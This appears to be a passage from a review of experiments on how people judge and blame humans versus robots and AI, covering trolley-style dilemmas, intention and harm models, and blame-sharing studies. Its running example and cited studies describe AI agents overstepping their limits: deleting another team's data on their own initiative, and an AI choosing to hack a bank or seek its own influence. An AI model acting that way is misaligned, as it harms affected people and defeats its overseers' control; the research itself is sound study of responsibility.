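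The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged. It also raises the possibility that people describe a harm as intended or only foreseen to fit a verdict they have already reached, much as they do in the Knobe effect. For example, someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save five people seems only to foresee the worker's death. If she does it to save a rare wildflower, we are tempted to say that she intended the death, although it plays the same part in her plan.

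An evaluator who labels a harm only as a "side effect" or a "means" may be recording disapproval as much as a finding. A counterfactual would be more useful, such as "The command would have freed the same space if a backup had existed."

### A robot at the switch

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, made the first comparison of people's moral judgements of humans and robots in a dilemma like these. Their two experiments had 316 participants in total. In the story, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" sees four miners in a train with no brakes, heading for a wall. The actor can direct the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. In the second experiment, participants learned what the actor did and then judged it:

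| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who called diverting the train wrong | 49% | 13% |
| Participants who called not diverting it wrong | 15% | 30% |
| Average blame for diverting it | 60 | 40 |
| Average blame for not diverting it | 12 | 29 |

People judged the human more harshly for acting than for doing nothing, but in their answers about wrongness, they judged the robot more harshly for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, summarise the earlier finding as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action. But in the blame ratings above, the robot, like the human, got more blame for acting (40) than for doing nothing (29). It is more accurate to say that the robot got less blame than the human for acting and more for failing to act.

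*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 2015 experiment with the same questions and 200 people, and found only a slight, non-significant effect in the same direction. If participants were divided evenly between the four versions, an effect as large as the one in the 2015 wrongness answers would have reached significance about 99% of the time, and one half that size only slightly more than half of the time. The replication therefore gives good reason to think that the original result was too large, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hidalgo and colleagues found a stronger effect in a later experiment, in which the person on the track was a relative of whoever pulled the lever.

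Work by the original group supports the effect more strongly, with some conditions. When Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story, people judged the robot differently from the human if it looked mechanical, but not if it looked humanoid. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene, although an earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found the American pattern. The three researchers suggest that people excuse a human who hesitates to sacrifice someone because they can easily imagine the human's reasons, but find a robot's reasons harder to imagine.

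People do not always judge humans more harshly for acting than for not acting, either. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, used a dilemma in which launching a drone strike puts a child at risk and cancelling it risks a terrorist attack. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that people in that study blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. Perhaps this is because a pilot who cancels seems to be abandoning a mission, which a repairman who leaves a switch alone does not.

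In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, people judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent accident victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. This gives reason to doubt that people want machines to save as many lives as possible. The paper's eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, used a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. People's apparent preference for robots that save more lives may therefore be partly a dislike of robots that do nothing.

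None of these experiments tests double effect, because within each experiment the researchers varied what the actor did, not whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

### Changing the role of the harm

Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, came closer by rewriting the mining story so that the single miner's death was clearly a means. Hitting him would slow the train and save the other four. Among the 199 participants, 36% of those who judged the action called it wrong, compared with 16% of those who judged inaction. Whether the actor was a human or a robot made no detectable difference.

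Scheutz and Malle suggest that people apply the same standard to humans and robots when the killing is a means, and different standards when it is a side effect. Among participants who judged the robot first, the share who called its action wrong rose from 13% in the side-effect version to 33% in the means version. Among those who judged the human first, it fell from 49% to 39%. If double effect explained these changes, people should have judged both actors more harshly in the means version.

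The two versions also came from different experiments with different participants, and they differed in other ways. The new story mentioned several times that the four miners would be saved. The old one never explained why the side rail was safe for them, so some readers may have assumed that the single miner's body would stop the train. Scheutz and Malle acknowledge both problems. In the later story that Komatsu and colleagues used, a long side rail slows the train, so the death is more clearly a side effect.

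Hristova and Grinberg's experiment is a better test because it varied the role of the harm within one study, along with the actor and the actor's choice. The actor was a man, a humanoid robot that thinks and feels like a person, or an automated control system. Before learning what the actor chose, participants said whether it should press the button:

| Actor | Should press, if the death is a means | Should press, if the death is a side effect | Difference |
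|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 79% | 19 points |
| Humanoid robot | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Automated system | 65% | 85% | 20 points |

Whether the death was a means or a by-product affected judgments of the machines about as much as judgments of the human. Hristova and Grinberg had expected a larger gap between judgments of humans and machines when the death was a means, but the results did not clearly show this. Each percentage came from only about 55 people, though, so the study could easily have missed a 20-point difference between the gap for means and the gap for by-products.

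Participants did judge humans and machines differently once they knew what the actor had done. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated pressing the button as more right than not pressing it for the humanoid robot (4.6 against 3.4) and the automated system (4.9 against 3.3). For the human, the ratings for pressing (3.7) and not pressing (4.2) did not differ significantly. This resembles the 2015 mining result, but the machine stories were set in 2050 and the human story gave no year, so the setting may have contributed to the difference.

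In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave Chinese students the classic trolley stories, replacing a railway worker with an "artificial intelligence program" in half of them. In the first experiment, 195 students judged the switch dilemma on 100-point scales. They rated the AI's conduct as less moral than the human's (53 against 62) and blamed it more (44 against 32), whether or not it diverted the trolley. But the bias against the AI depended on the question, as the students did not rate its conduct as significantly more wrong or less permissible.

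In the second experiment, 194 students judged the footbridge dilemma. They rated pushing as much less moral than not pushing (38 against 64), and it made no detectable difference who pushed.

A third experiment gave 236 students both dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the first two experiments, but that overstates the agreement for the AI. In the switch dilemma, the gap in blame between AI and human shrank from 12 points to about 4. There was also a gap in permissibility (50 for the AI, 59 for the human), although the first experiment had found none. People may well be uneasy about an AI making this decision, but the experiments have not yet found that unease twice on the same scale.

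The third experiment gives more evidence about the role of the harm. Students rated sacrificing one person as more wrong in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma, by 11.3 points when the actor was human and 11.5 when it was an AI. This agrees well with Hristova and Grinberg's result. But in the footbridge dilemma the actor also pushes the person, so the difference may not be due only to the harm being a means. Students may also have wondered how a computer program could push someone off a bridge.

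| Study | Means against side effect | Action against inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, mining dilemma | No | Yes |
| Hidalgo and colleagues, replication | No | Yes |
| Malle and Scheutz | No | Yes |
| Komatsu and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Malle and colleagues, drone strike | No | Yes, as launching or cancelling |
| *Innocence over utilitarianism* | No | No, the actor always rescues someone |
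| Scheutz and Malle | Only by comparison with the 2015 study | Yes |
| Hristova and Grinberg | Yes, with the same button press | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, third experiment | Yes, but mixed with pushing | Yes |

If Hristova and Grinberg's result carries over to the disk-space case, people will object more to an agent that destroys the survey data to end a reservation than to one that loses the data while clearing space, and the difference will be about as large as it would be for a human employee. But their dilemmas are unusually easy to weigh because the harm and the benefit are both counted in lives, whereas the engineer has to compare a punctual release with another team's data.

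## How people weigh intention, harm and benefit

The engineer has to weigh what the agent intended and how much harm and good it did to decide whether the release could justify the loss of the survey data. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues argue that the weights depend on who acted, with people judging humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people are less forgiving of a machine than of a human when physical harm looks accidental.

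### The model behind the claim

For the book's experiments, Hidalgo and colleagues recruited 5,904 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each person to read only about humans or only about machines. Each participant judged seven or eight of more than 80 scenarios. In one, an excavator digs through an unmarked grave. In another, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and hits a pedestrian. About 150 to 200 people judged each version of a scenario.

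Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1. Harm and intention start from none at all. Wrongness runs from "extremely right" at 0, through neutral at 0.5, to "extremely wrong" at 1. The researchers then used more than 27,000 responses to estimate one equation for human actors and another for machines:

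W = B1·H + B2·I + B3·H·I

W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention. B3 measures how far harm and intention reinforce each other.

| Actor | Harm (B1) | Intention (B2) | Harm × intention (B3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

The negative numbers for intention arise because some of the scenarios describe good deeds, such as correcting an unfair admissions decision. A good deed seems more right when the actor does it on purpose, so when there is little harm, people judge more intentional acts as less wrong.

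For an action with a harm rating of 0.8, the effect of intention on wrongness is B2 + 0.8 × B3, which is 0.074 for a machine and 0.247 for a human. If the intention rating rises from 0.2 to 0.9, wrongness rises by about 0.05 for the machine and 0.17 for the human. This difference is the basis for saying that people judge humans by their intentions.

The same equations show that harm matters a great deal for humans too. If intention stays at 0.2 and harm rises from 0.2 to 0.9, wrongness rises by 0.28 for a machine and 0.20 for a human. Even for the human, this rise in harm has slightly more effect than the rise in intention did. Once intention is above about 0.78, extra harm raises wrongness more for a human than for a machine.

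Intention alone explains at most 2% of the variation in how wrong people judge an action to be, whether the actor is a human or a machine, while harm alone explains more than 40%. Intention explains so little partly because it makes good deeds seem better and bad deeds seem worse, and these effects offset each other. Even so, the claim that people judge humans by their intentions overstates these results. Hidalgo goes further in the Scientific American article *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, writing that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines. The book is more careful and notes that the combined effect of harm and intention is significant for machines too.

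### Ratings that depend on the actor

Harm and intention are participants' opinions, which depend on whether the actor is a human or a machine, although the model treats them as facts about a scenario. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people tend to rate a human's action as either very intentional or hardly intentional, and a machine's as somewhere in between. For example, when a car swerves to avoid a falling tree, people attribute more intention to a self-driving car than to a human driver.

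This makes the two equations hard to compare. Suppose people give the unchecked deletion an intention score of 0.1 when an employee does it, because they see it as an accident, but 0.4 when an agent does it. The model then compares the agent's deletion with human actions that also scored 0.4, which would be more deliberate than the employee's deletion. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They call their approach a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even its users would consider untrue, and present the model as a rough description.

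Noisy ratings could also explain some of the difference. If people are unsure what "intentional" means for a machine, their ratings of intention will be noisier, which usually makes the apparent effect of intention smaller. Intention could therefore get a smaller weight in the equation for machines even if it matters just as much as it does for humans.

The question about intention was also broad. Participants said whether the *action* was intentional, not whether the actor foresaw or intended the *harm*. In all three versions of the disk-space case, the agent deleted the folder on purpose, so a reviewer could give all three the same high rating, whether or not the agent had read the survey team's note.

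### A British version of the experiment

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, estimated the same kind of equation with 625 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone read nine scenarios about Alice, who was either a human or a machine described in one of four ways. Intention now had a positive coefficient for both kinds of actor, 0.372 for humans and 0.216 for machines, probably because none of the scenarios had a good result, so there were no intentional good deeds to lower the coefficient.

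The table applies the published coefficients from both studies to the same changes. In each row, one rating rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while the other stays at 0.8.

| Change | Added wrongness, machine | Added wrongness, human |
|---|---|---|
| More intention, US study | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| More intention, UK study | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| More harm, US study | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| More harm, UK study | 0.32 | 0.27 |

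In both studies, intention matters more when people judge humans than when they judge machines. But it matters more for machines in the UK study than for humans in the US study, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which scenarios people read.

The UK equations also predict that people excuse a serious accident more readily when a human causes it than when a machine does, but judge deliberate harm by either about equally. With harm at 0.9 and intention at 0.1, the predicted wrongness is about 0.54 for a machine and 0.40 for a human. Raising intention to 0.9 changes these predictions to 0.82 and 0.86.

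Zhang and colleagues tested whether this depends on the kind of mind people imagine the machine has. They described some machines as having more *agency* (the ability to plan and act) and some as having more *experience* (the ability to feel). More experience made no reliable difference. With more agency, judgements of the machine moved closer to judgements of the human, and the average gap between the two equations fell from 0.068 to 0.030.

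The researchers conclude that perceived agency makes harm count for less and intention count for more. The claim about harm is convincing, at least for actions that seem fairly unintentional, as most of the actions in the study did. The claim about intention is weaker because the researchers simplified their equations by dropping every coefficient that was not significant in both of their statistical models, including a negative one that links agency and intention. With that coefficient restored, agency makes almost no difference to the weight of intention at the median level of harm.

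### The tsunami

In one of the book's scenarios, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm has to choose between two plans. One is certain to save half the town, and the other has a 50% chance of saving everyone. On average, both plans save 5,000 people.

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote three endings and gave each participant one ending with one actor.

| Ending | How people judged the politician, compared with the algorithm |
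|---|---|
| Tries to save everyone and fails | More likeable, more moral and less harmful, but about equally intentional |
| Tries to save everyone and succeeds | More likeable, more moral and more intentional, and a better candidate for hiring or promotion |
| Saves half the town | More intentional, with almost no other difference |

The researchers found similar results when they replaced the tsunami with a forest fire or a hurricane. After the failed rescue, people preferred the politician. They also evaluated the machine's action negatively and the human's positively, although the same number of people had died (Hidalgo, 2021, *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*).

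*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the actor could have known beforehand. The first two endings follow from the same decision at the same odds, so any difference in how people judge the decision must come from the ending. If people judge machines by their outcomes, the difference between success and failure should be larger for the algorithm than for the politician. People should also judge the algorithm favorably when the rescue succeeds, but they still preferred the politician.

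A simpler explanation is that people give a human more credit than a machine for trying to save everyone, whatever the outcome. That would explain why the politician had an advantage in both risky endings but almost none after the compromise. Hidalgo and colleagues similarly suggest that people see the politician who fails as a moral agent who tried to do the right thing, and the algorithm that fails as a defective system. They also point to *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. This could explain the politician's advantage after the failed rescue, but not after the successful one.

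Most people blame a lucky and an unlucky actor equally when they read about the two side by side. But the engineer sees only one outcome. If the folder that the agent deleted without opening had contained leftover build files, she would probably never have thought about the risk the agent took.

### Why the groundwater result looks different

Stuart and Kneer's experiment seems to contradict the slogan that people judge machines by outcomes. What Jarvis knew affected ratings of wrongness far more than whether anybody fell ill did. The experiment found no sign that knowledge mattered less for the robot than for the human (p = .575), although it should have if the slogan were right. A bad outcome also appeared to reduce blame for the robot (the inverse outcome effect), when it should have increased it.

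The most important difference between the studies is probably whether participants were told the actor's mental state. Stuart and Kneer told participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Most of the scenarios in *How Humans Judge Machines* leave readers to infer what the actor was thinking, which is harder when the actor is a machine. People may consider a machine's mental state when they are told what it is, and rely on the harm when they are not. An engineer who sees only the deletion command might then treat the agent more harshly than she would treat an employee, because she is less willing to assume that the agent made an innocent mistake.

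In the groundwater story, only the weather determines whether the ending is harmful. In the model of wrongness, harm ratings cover dozens of different actions, from plagiarised lyrics to fatal accidents, and people may rate the harm as high partly because the action seemed careless or cruel. A large coefficient for harm therefore doesn't measure outcome bias. The tsunami endings are a fairer comparison with the groundwater story.

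Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judge machines more harshly than humans in scenarios with physical harm, and humans slightly more harshly in scenarios about unfairness. But the kind of harm can't be the whole explanation, because participants did not judge the robot more harshly for the polluted groundwater, which made people seriously ill. The influence of the kind of harm still makes it harder to predict how people would judge the loss of survey data, which involves neither physical harm nor unfairness.

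Cushman (2008) found that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on the actor's mental states, while judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether the actor caused the harm. This distinction can't explain why the findings of *How Humans Judge Machines* and Stuart and Kneer conflict, because both asked about wrongness. Their scales may matter more. Participants in *How Humans Judge Machines* could call the politician's failed rescue "right", but Stuart and Kneer's scale started at "not at all" wrong, so their participants couldn't give credit.

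Cushman also reports a result that resembles the inverse outcome effect. When someone tries to cause harm and fails, people blame and punish that person less if the same harm then happens through another cause than if it never happens. Cushman proposes that in one process of moral judgement, people start from a harmful result and look for whoever caused it. This fits Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people look past the robot for a responsible human.

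### When the action also does good

The model of wrongness has no term for benefit. It would give the disk-space deletion the same score whether the release fixed a spelling mistake or kept a hospital's systems running, unless the benefit changed how harmful or intentional the deletion seemed.

In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, Engelmann and Waldmann tested the role of benefit by keeping the harm the same and changing the good that came with it. In one story, a prime minister called Suzy can redirect a river towards the Aba tribe by opening a dam. She knows that this could leave another tribe, the Beba, without water. She doesn't want to harm anyone, but she opens the dam, and all ten Beba die of thirst.

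The action benefited 1, 5, 20 or 100 people. In the *saving* versions, they would have died without the water. In the *improving* versions, they were already well, and the water made them healthier. Other stories used animals or plants instead of people. The 432 participants included in the analysis rated from 1 to 10 how justified the action was and how responsible the actor was for the deaths.

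| What changed | Effect on how justified the action seemed | Effect on responsibility for the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Saving instead of improving | Large increase (25% of the variation) | Small decrease, from 9.12 to 8.09 |
| More beneficiaries | Modest increase (6% of the variation) | None detected |

The kind of benefit affected people's judgments much more than the amount. When the action saved lives, the only clear differences were between saving one person and saving 20 or 100. Saving 100 was not judged significantly more justified than saving five, although ten people died in both cases. When the action only improved lives, the number of beneficiaries made no clear difference.

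Engelmann and Waldmann propose that people compare what happens to everyone with the action and without it. Suppose being healthy is worth 10 points, being dead 0 and being unusually healthy 12. Saving a dying person is then worth 10 points, and making a healthy person unusually healthy is worth only 2. Their second experiment gave this idea some initial support.

The findings suggest that a release would do little to justify the lost data if it only added a useful feature, even for very many users. It would do more if it prevented harm, such as a security fault exposing patients' records. In either case, the reviewer would probably still hold the actor responsible for the loss, since the average responsibility rating for the deaths was above 8 out of 10 even in the saving versions.

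Participants also rated the action as more justified when they answered the questions about responsibility first (4.88) than when they answered them afterwards (4.12). A review form that puts "Was this justified?" before "Who is responsible for the loss?" might produce slightly harsher answers to the first question.

A related paper, Johnson and Ahn's *Principles of moral accounting*, reports nine studies of good and bad acts that happen separately. In one example, a woman drops litter and then picks up the same amount. People blame her less than someone who only litters, but they still blame her, even though the street is no dirtier than before. Picking up twice as much barely reduces the blame further. People praise a good act more if it comes after the harm instead of before it, and if it repairs a similar kind of harm.

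Johnson and Ahn attribute much of this to what the acts reveal about a person's character. Their results apply less directly to the disk-space deletion, where one command caused both the harm and the benefit. They suggest that people would judge an agent more favorably for recovering part of the survey data afterwards than for pointing out how well the release had gone. This assumes that people judge an agent's character as they do a person's.

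### Benefits produced by machines

Both of those research projects used human actors. There is some evidence that people give machines less credit for good results. In the City Journal interview *Man Judging Machine*, Hidalgo says that people tend to take improvements made by machines for granted. The successful tsunami rescue fits this, and so do the scenarios about correcting a biased decision, where a human got more credit than a machine. If a machine's good results count for less, they might also do less to offset its harms. But those scenarios don't test this, because they involve a benefit and no harm.

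The sacrificial dilemmas involve both harm and benefit, and they suggest that people accept the sacrifice from a robot at least as readily as from a human. In a follow-up to their replication of the mining dilemma, Hidalgo and colleagues asked 711 people to judge both a repairman and a robot. When the miner who died was a stranger, 31% said it was wrong for the human to sacrifice him to save four others, and 21% said it was wrong for the robot. Participants also blamed the robot less overall, giving it an average of 37 out of 100, compared with 45 for the human.

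When the single miner was the repairman's father, 39% of participants said it was wrong for the repairman to sacrifice him to save four others, and 20% said it was wrong to do nothing. In the robot's version, the miner was the person who had built it, and participants did not judge acting and doing nothing significantly differently. The personal tie therefore changed how people weighed one life against four when the agent was human, but had no detectable effect when it was a robot.

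Four lives were saved in every version, so the experiment can't show how much saving them made the death seem less wrong. A direct test would put an algorithm in charge of Suzy's dam and vary the number of people it saves. If people take a machine's benefits for granted, saving 100 people instead of one should improve their opinion of the algorithm less than it improves their opinion of Suzy.

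## How responsibility is divided between the agent and the people around it

After judging how bad the deletion was, a reviewer still has to decide whom to blame. The agent ran the command, the engineer gave it the task and access to a shared server, and the developer released an agent that would delete another team's folder. The most detailed evidence on how people divide blame between such parties comes from five experiments about a hacked bank.

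### A user, an AI and a hacked bank

In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants in the UK and the US judged a scenario in which Henry Brown uses a popular general-purpose AI. The AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the result.

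The first experiment had 50 participants and used a story in which Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides on its own to do this by hacking. The second experiment repeats that story and adds two others, with about 55 people reading each. In one, Brown tells the AI to hack the bank. In the other, he only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides to get rich to increase its own influence.

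| Story | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking (first experiment) | 45.0 | 78.4 |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking (second experiment) | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Brown orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame depended heavily on who chose the hacking, although the AI carried it out every time. Whether the AI also chose the goal had no detectable effect. Even when Brown had asked for nothing, people blamed him about as much (49.4) as they blamed the AI for obeying a criminal order (47.4).

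Blame depended on more than how necessary people thought each party was for the harm. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants blamed him almost twice as much as the AI, even though they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI.

In all these stories the harm is a means, because the AI gets the money by taking it from the bank and its clients. In the instructed deletion, the survey team's loss is a side effect, and people may blame an agent less for a side effect. The users also know different things. Brown knows he is ordering a crime, whereas the engineer thinks the folder contains leftover build files, so Brown's score of 86.7 is a poor guide to how much people would blame her.

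### Reversing the roles

In the third experiment, the AI gives the instructions and Brown does the hacking. About 80 people read each version.

| Story | Blame for whoever gave the instruction | Blame for whoever did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders hacking, AI does it | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| AI orders hacking, human does it | 57.3 | 87.1 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
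| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 25.9 | 93.9 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, people blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the order or obeyed it. When the instruction was only to make money, people put most of the blame on whoever chose to hack. But they still blamed the human about 20 points more than the AI for choosing to hack, and about 24 points more for giving the instruction.

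Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an order. This fits a finding they cite from Cheung and colleagues (2024) that when one human instructs another, people usually treat the one who acts as the main cause. But Carro and Lagnado did not measure how free participants thought the AI was. They also compared participants from two separate experiments, and those who read the reversed stories were about seven years older on average. One of the reversed stories calls the AI "rogue", which may have led participants to blame it more.

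### Adding the developer and dividing the AI

The fourth experiment adds a developer who is also at fault. In the story where Brown orders the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the story where Brown only asks for money, the developer skipped tests that could have predicted the failure.

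| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking, developer ignored a warning | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Brown asks for money, developer skipped tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

People blamed the developer more than the AI in both stories. They blamed the developer about equally for ignoring a warning and for failing to look for one (77.8 and 82.2, not a significant difference).

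When Brown only asked for money, participants blamed him less than in the second experiment, which had no developer (36.4 against 49.7, p = .044). Their blame of the AI did not fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human changes how people judge the humans but not how they judge the AI.

That conclusion is shaky, because Brown's blame did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The new story also leaves out the political campaign and has Brown go shopping while the AI works unsupervised, which should make him look worse. The first experiment leaves out the campaign too, so it is a closer match in that respect. Brown's blame there was 45.0, and a comparison based on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about .17.

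The fifth experiment has no developer and describes the AI as two parts, a language model that interprets the request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carries them out. When Brown ordered the hacking, people blamed the two parts about equally (48.1 and 49.7) and Brown far more (92.9). When he only asked for money, people blamed the tool somewhat more than the model (79.3 against 69.9, p = .039) and Brown much less than either (28.2).

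Brown's request was the same as before, and the AI's two parts received, on average, almost exactly as much blame as the undivided AI had. But participants blamed Brown over 20 points less than in the second experiment and about 17 points less than in the first. Similarly, if a technical report on the disk-space deletion described the planner, the command runner and the permission system separately, readers might blame the engineer less, even though she had done nothing different.

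### Why blame has no fixed total

When Brown ordered the hacking, he and the AI received about 134 points of blame between them. When the developer was added, the total rose to about 215, and neither Brown nor the AI received less blame than before. This makes sense if people judge each party by its own conduct. A developer who ignores a warning does something wrong, but that doesn't make ordering a robbery any less wrong.

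Some costs do have a fixed total. If it costs £10,000 to reconstruct the survey data, every pound that the developer pays is a pound that somebody else doesn't have to. Researchers sometimes treat blame in the same way, by asking people to divide 100 points between the parties or to place a slider between two of them. Four variants of the disk-space case show what such a question can miss:

| Variant | The engineer | The agent | Plausible shares |
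|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the survey team's note and deletes the folder on its own initiative | Set a reasonable task | Went ahead despite a known loss | Mostly the agent |
| The engineer and the agent both know about the data, she orders the deletion and it obeys | Ordered a known loss | Carried out a known loss | Perhaps 50–50 |
| Both wrongly assume that the folder holds build files | Failed to check | Failed to check | Perhaps 50–50 |
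| A disk fault makes the folder look empty to anyone who checks | Did nothing wrong | Did nothing wrong | 50–50, for want of a better answer |

The last three variants could produce identical shares, even though the blame ranges from severe to none. With separate scales, a reviewer could give both parties 90 in the second variant, 40 in the third and 0 in the fourth. Separate scales also allow the engineer's blame to rise without lowering the agent's. If she had ignored a request to restrict the agent's permissions in the first variant, she would have acted worse, but the agent's actions would have been the same.

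*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides evidence that the type of question changes the result. Joo tested whether people blame an AI more, and the humans less, when the AI seems to have a mind. In the first study, 180 people read about machines that had done things like labelling photos of Black people as gorillas or putting high-status staff first in the queue for vaccines. On average, they assigned 40% of the responsibility to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

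The second study measured blame on separate seven-point scales. Some participants read a plain description of the AI, and others read that it was a tall man of 30 who owned a dog and liked *Star Wars*. The personal details raised the AI's average blame from 2.36 to 3.03. But the company's blame did not fall. It averaged 6.04 with the details and 5.63 without them, and the difference was not significant.

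In the third study, Joo again asked people to divide 100% of the responsibility, this time in a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. The AI's share was 10.2% when it had a personality and 5.8% when it didn't. The company's share was 23.2% with the personality and 29.5% without it. Joo treats this as a possible sign of scapegoating. But the shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI left less for the others combined, and the result may only reflect the way Joo asked the question. Joo also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. Neither difference would be significant in an ordinary two-tailed test.

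### Working beside an AI

Joo's experiments varied how human the AI seemed, but an AI might also change how people assign blame just by taking a human colleague's place. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, that used stories about teams of two. In the stories, an employee handles bank loans with either an AI or another employee, and an audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The stories leave out which team member caused the mistake.

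Participants gave the human more responsibility when the other team member was an AI:

| Experiment | Whose responsibility | With an AI | With a human | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | An employee's | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
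| 4 | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect appeared in every experiment, and in the second it was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial records. But in the last three experiments, participants used sliders that ran from one team member to the other, so a score of 65 for the human left 35 for the AI. People may have thought the human more responsible than usual, or only the AI less responsible than a human colleague. The slider in the first experiment ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which is closer to rating one person separately, and the effect there was the smallest.

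Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to *perceived autonomy*, the degree to which each team member seems free to act independently. In the second experiment, differences in autonomy ratings could account for a little under half of the effect. In the fourth experiment, people saw much less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, but *mind perception*, the mental capacities people credit to an actor, did not account for the effect.

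The comparison favours autonomy, however, because participants rated both autonomy and responsibility on sliders between the two team members, whereas they rated the AI's or colleague's mind on an ordinary seven-point scale. Someone who simply leaned towards the human would do so for both autonomy and responsibility. Joo's results don't settle the matter either, because the AI with a personality in the third study could also "make intentional decisions", which makes it sound more autonomous.

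Participants accepted more responsibility when they worked with an AI, which Nyilasy and colleagues find remarkable because people usually try to avoid blame. But the mistakes were imaginary and had no consequences for anyone's job. In the fourth experiment, people still gave themselves less responsibility than they gave a stranger called Jo. Dong and Bocian (2024), whom Joo cites, found that people hold an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. An engineer who has to explain the loss to the survey team has a stronger reason to blame the agent than any of these participants did.

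### Overseers left with one option

An AI can also make people feel less responsible by narrowing their choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but an AI disabled any it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. They could also reject every option, but rarely did. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

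Afterwards, people left with one option felt less morally responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference, so a choice between two actions was apparently enough to make people feel responsible.

Faas and colleagues found no difference between people with one option and people with six in how responsible participants held the AI's developer. Ratings of the AI's responsibility did differ between these groups, although the paper's abstract states that they didn't.

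Besides the number of options, people's earlier success may help explain the result. The AI never removed the correct action in the first nine emergencies, so people with one option only had to click it, and they made better decisions than the other groups. The final crash may have felt more like the AI's failure because everything had gone well until then.

These results are consistent with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, who compared an AI with a human colleague and did not vary how much choice the person had. These results also do not show how much a reviewer would blame an overseer. An overseer who clicked the only available button may feel that she had no choice, while a reviewer sees that she approved the action.

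An engineer whose agent asks her to approve a deletion has more of a choice than these overseers, who could not have saved the drone even by rejecting every action. She can save the survey data by refusing, but her choice is meaningful only if she can see from the prompt what is in the folder.

### Explanations and blaming the machine

Some researchers hope that AI systems that explain their decisions will make it easier to hold humans responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested this in three studies with 1,153 people. The studies used stories about an AI that rejects a job applicant and a hospital AI that gives low priority to a patient with symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure. The AI gave no explanation, an ordinary one (such as the applicant's lack of experience) or a discriminatory one (such as the patient being a woman).

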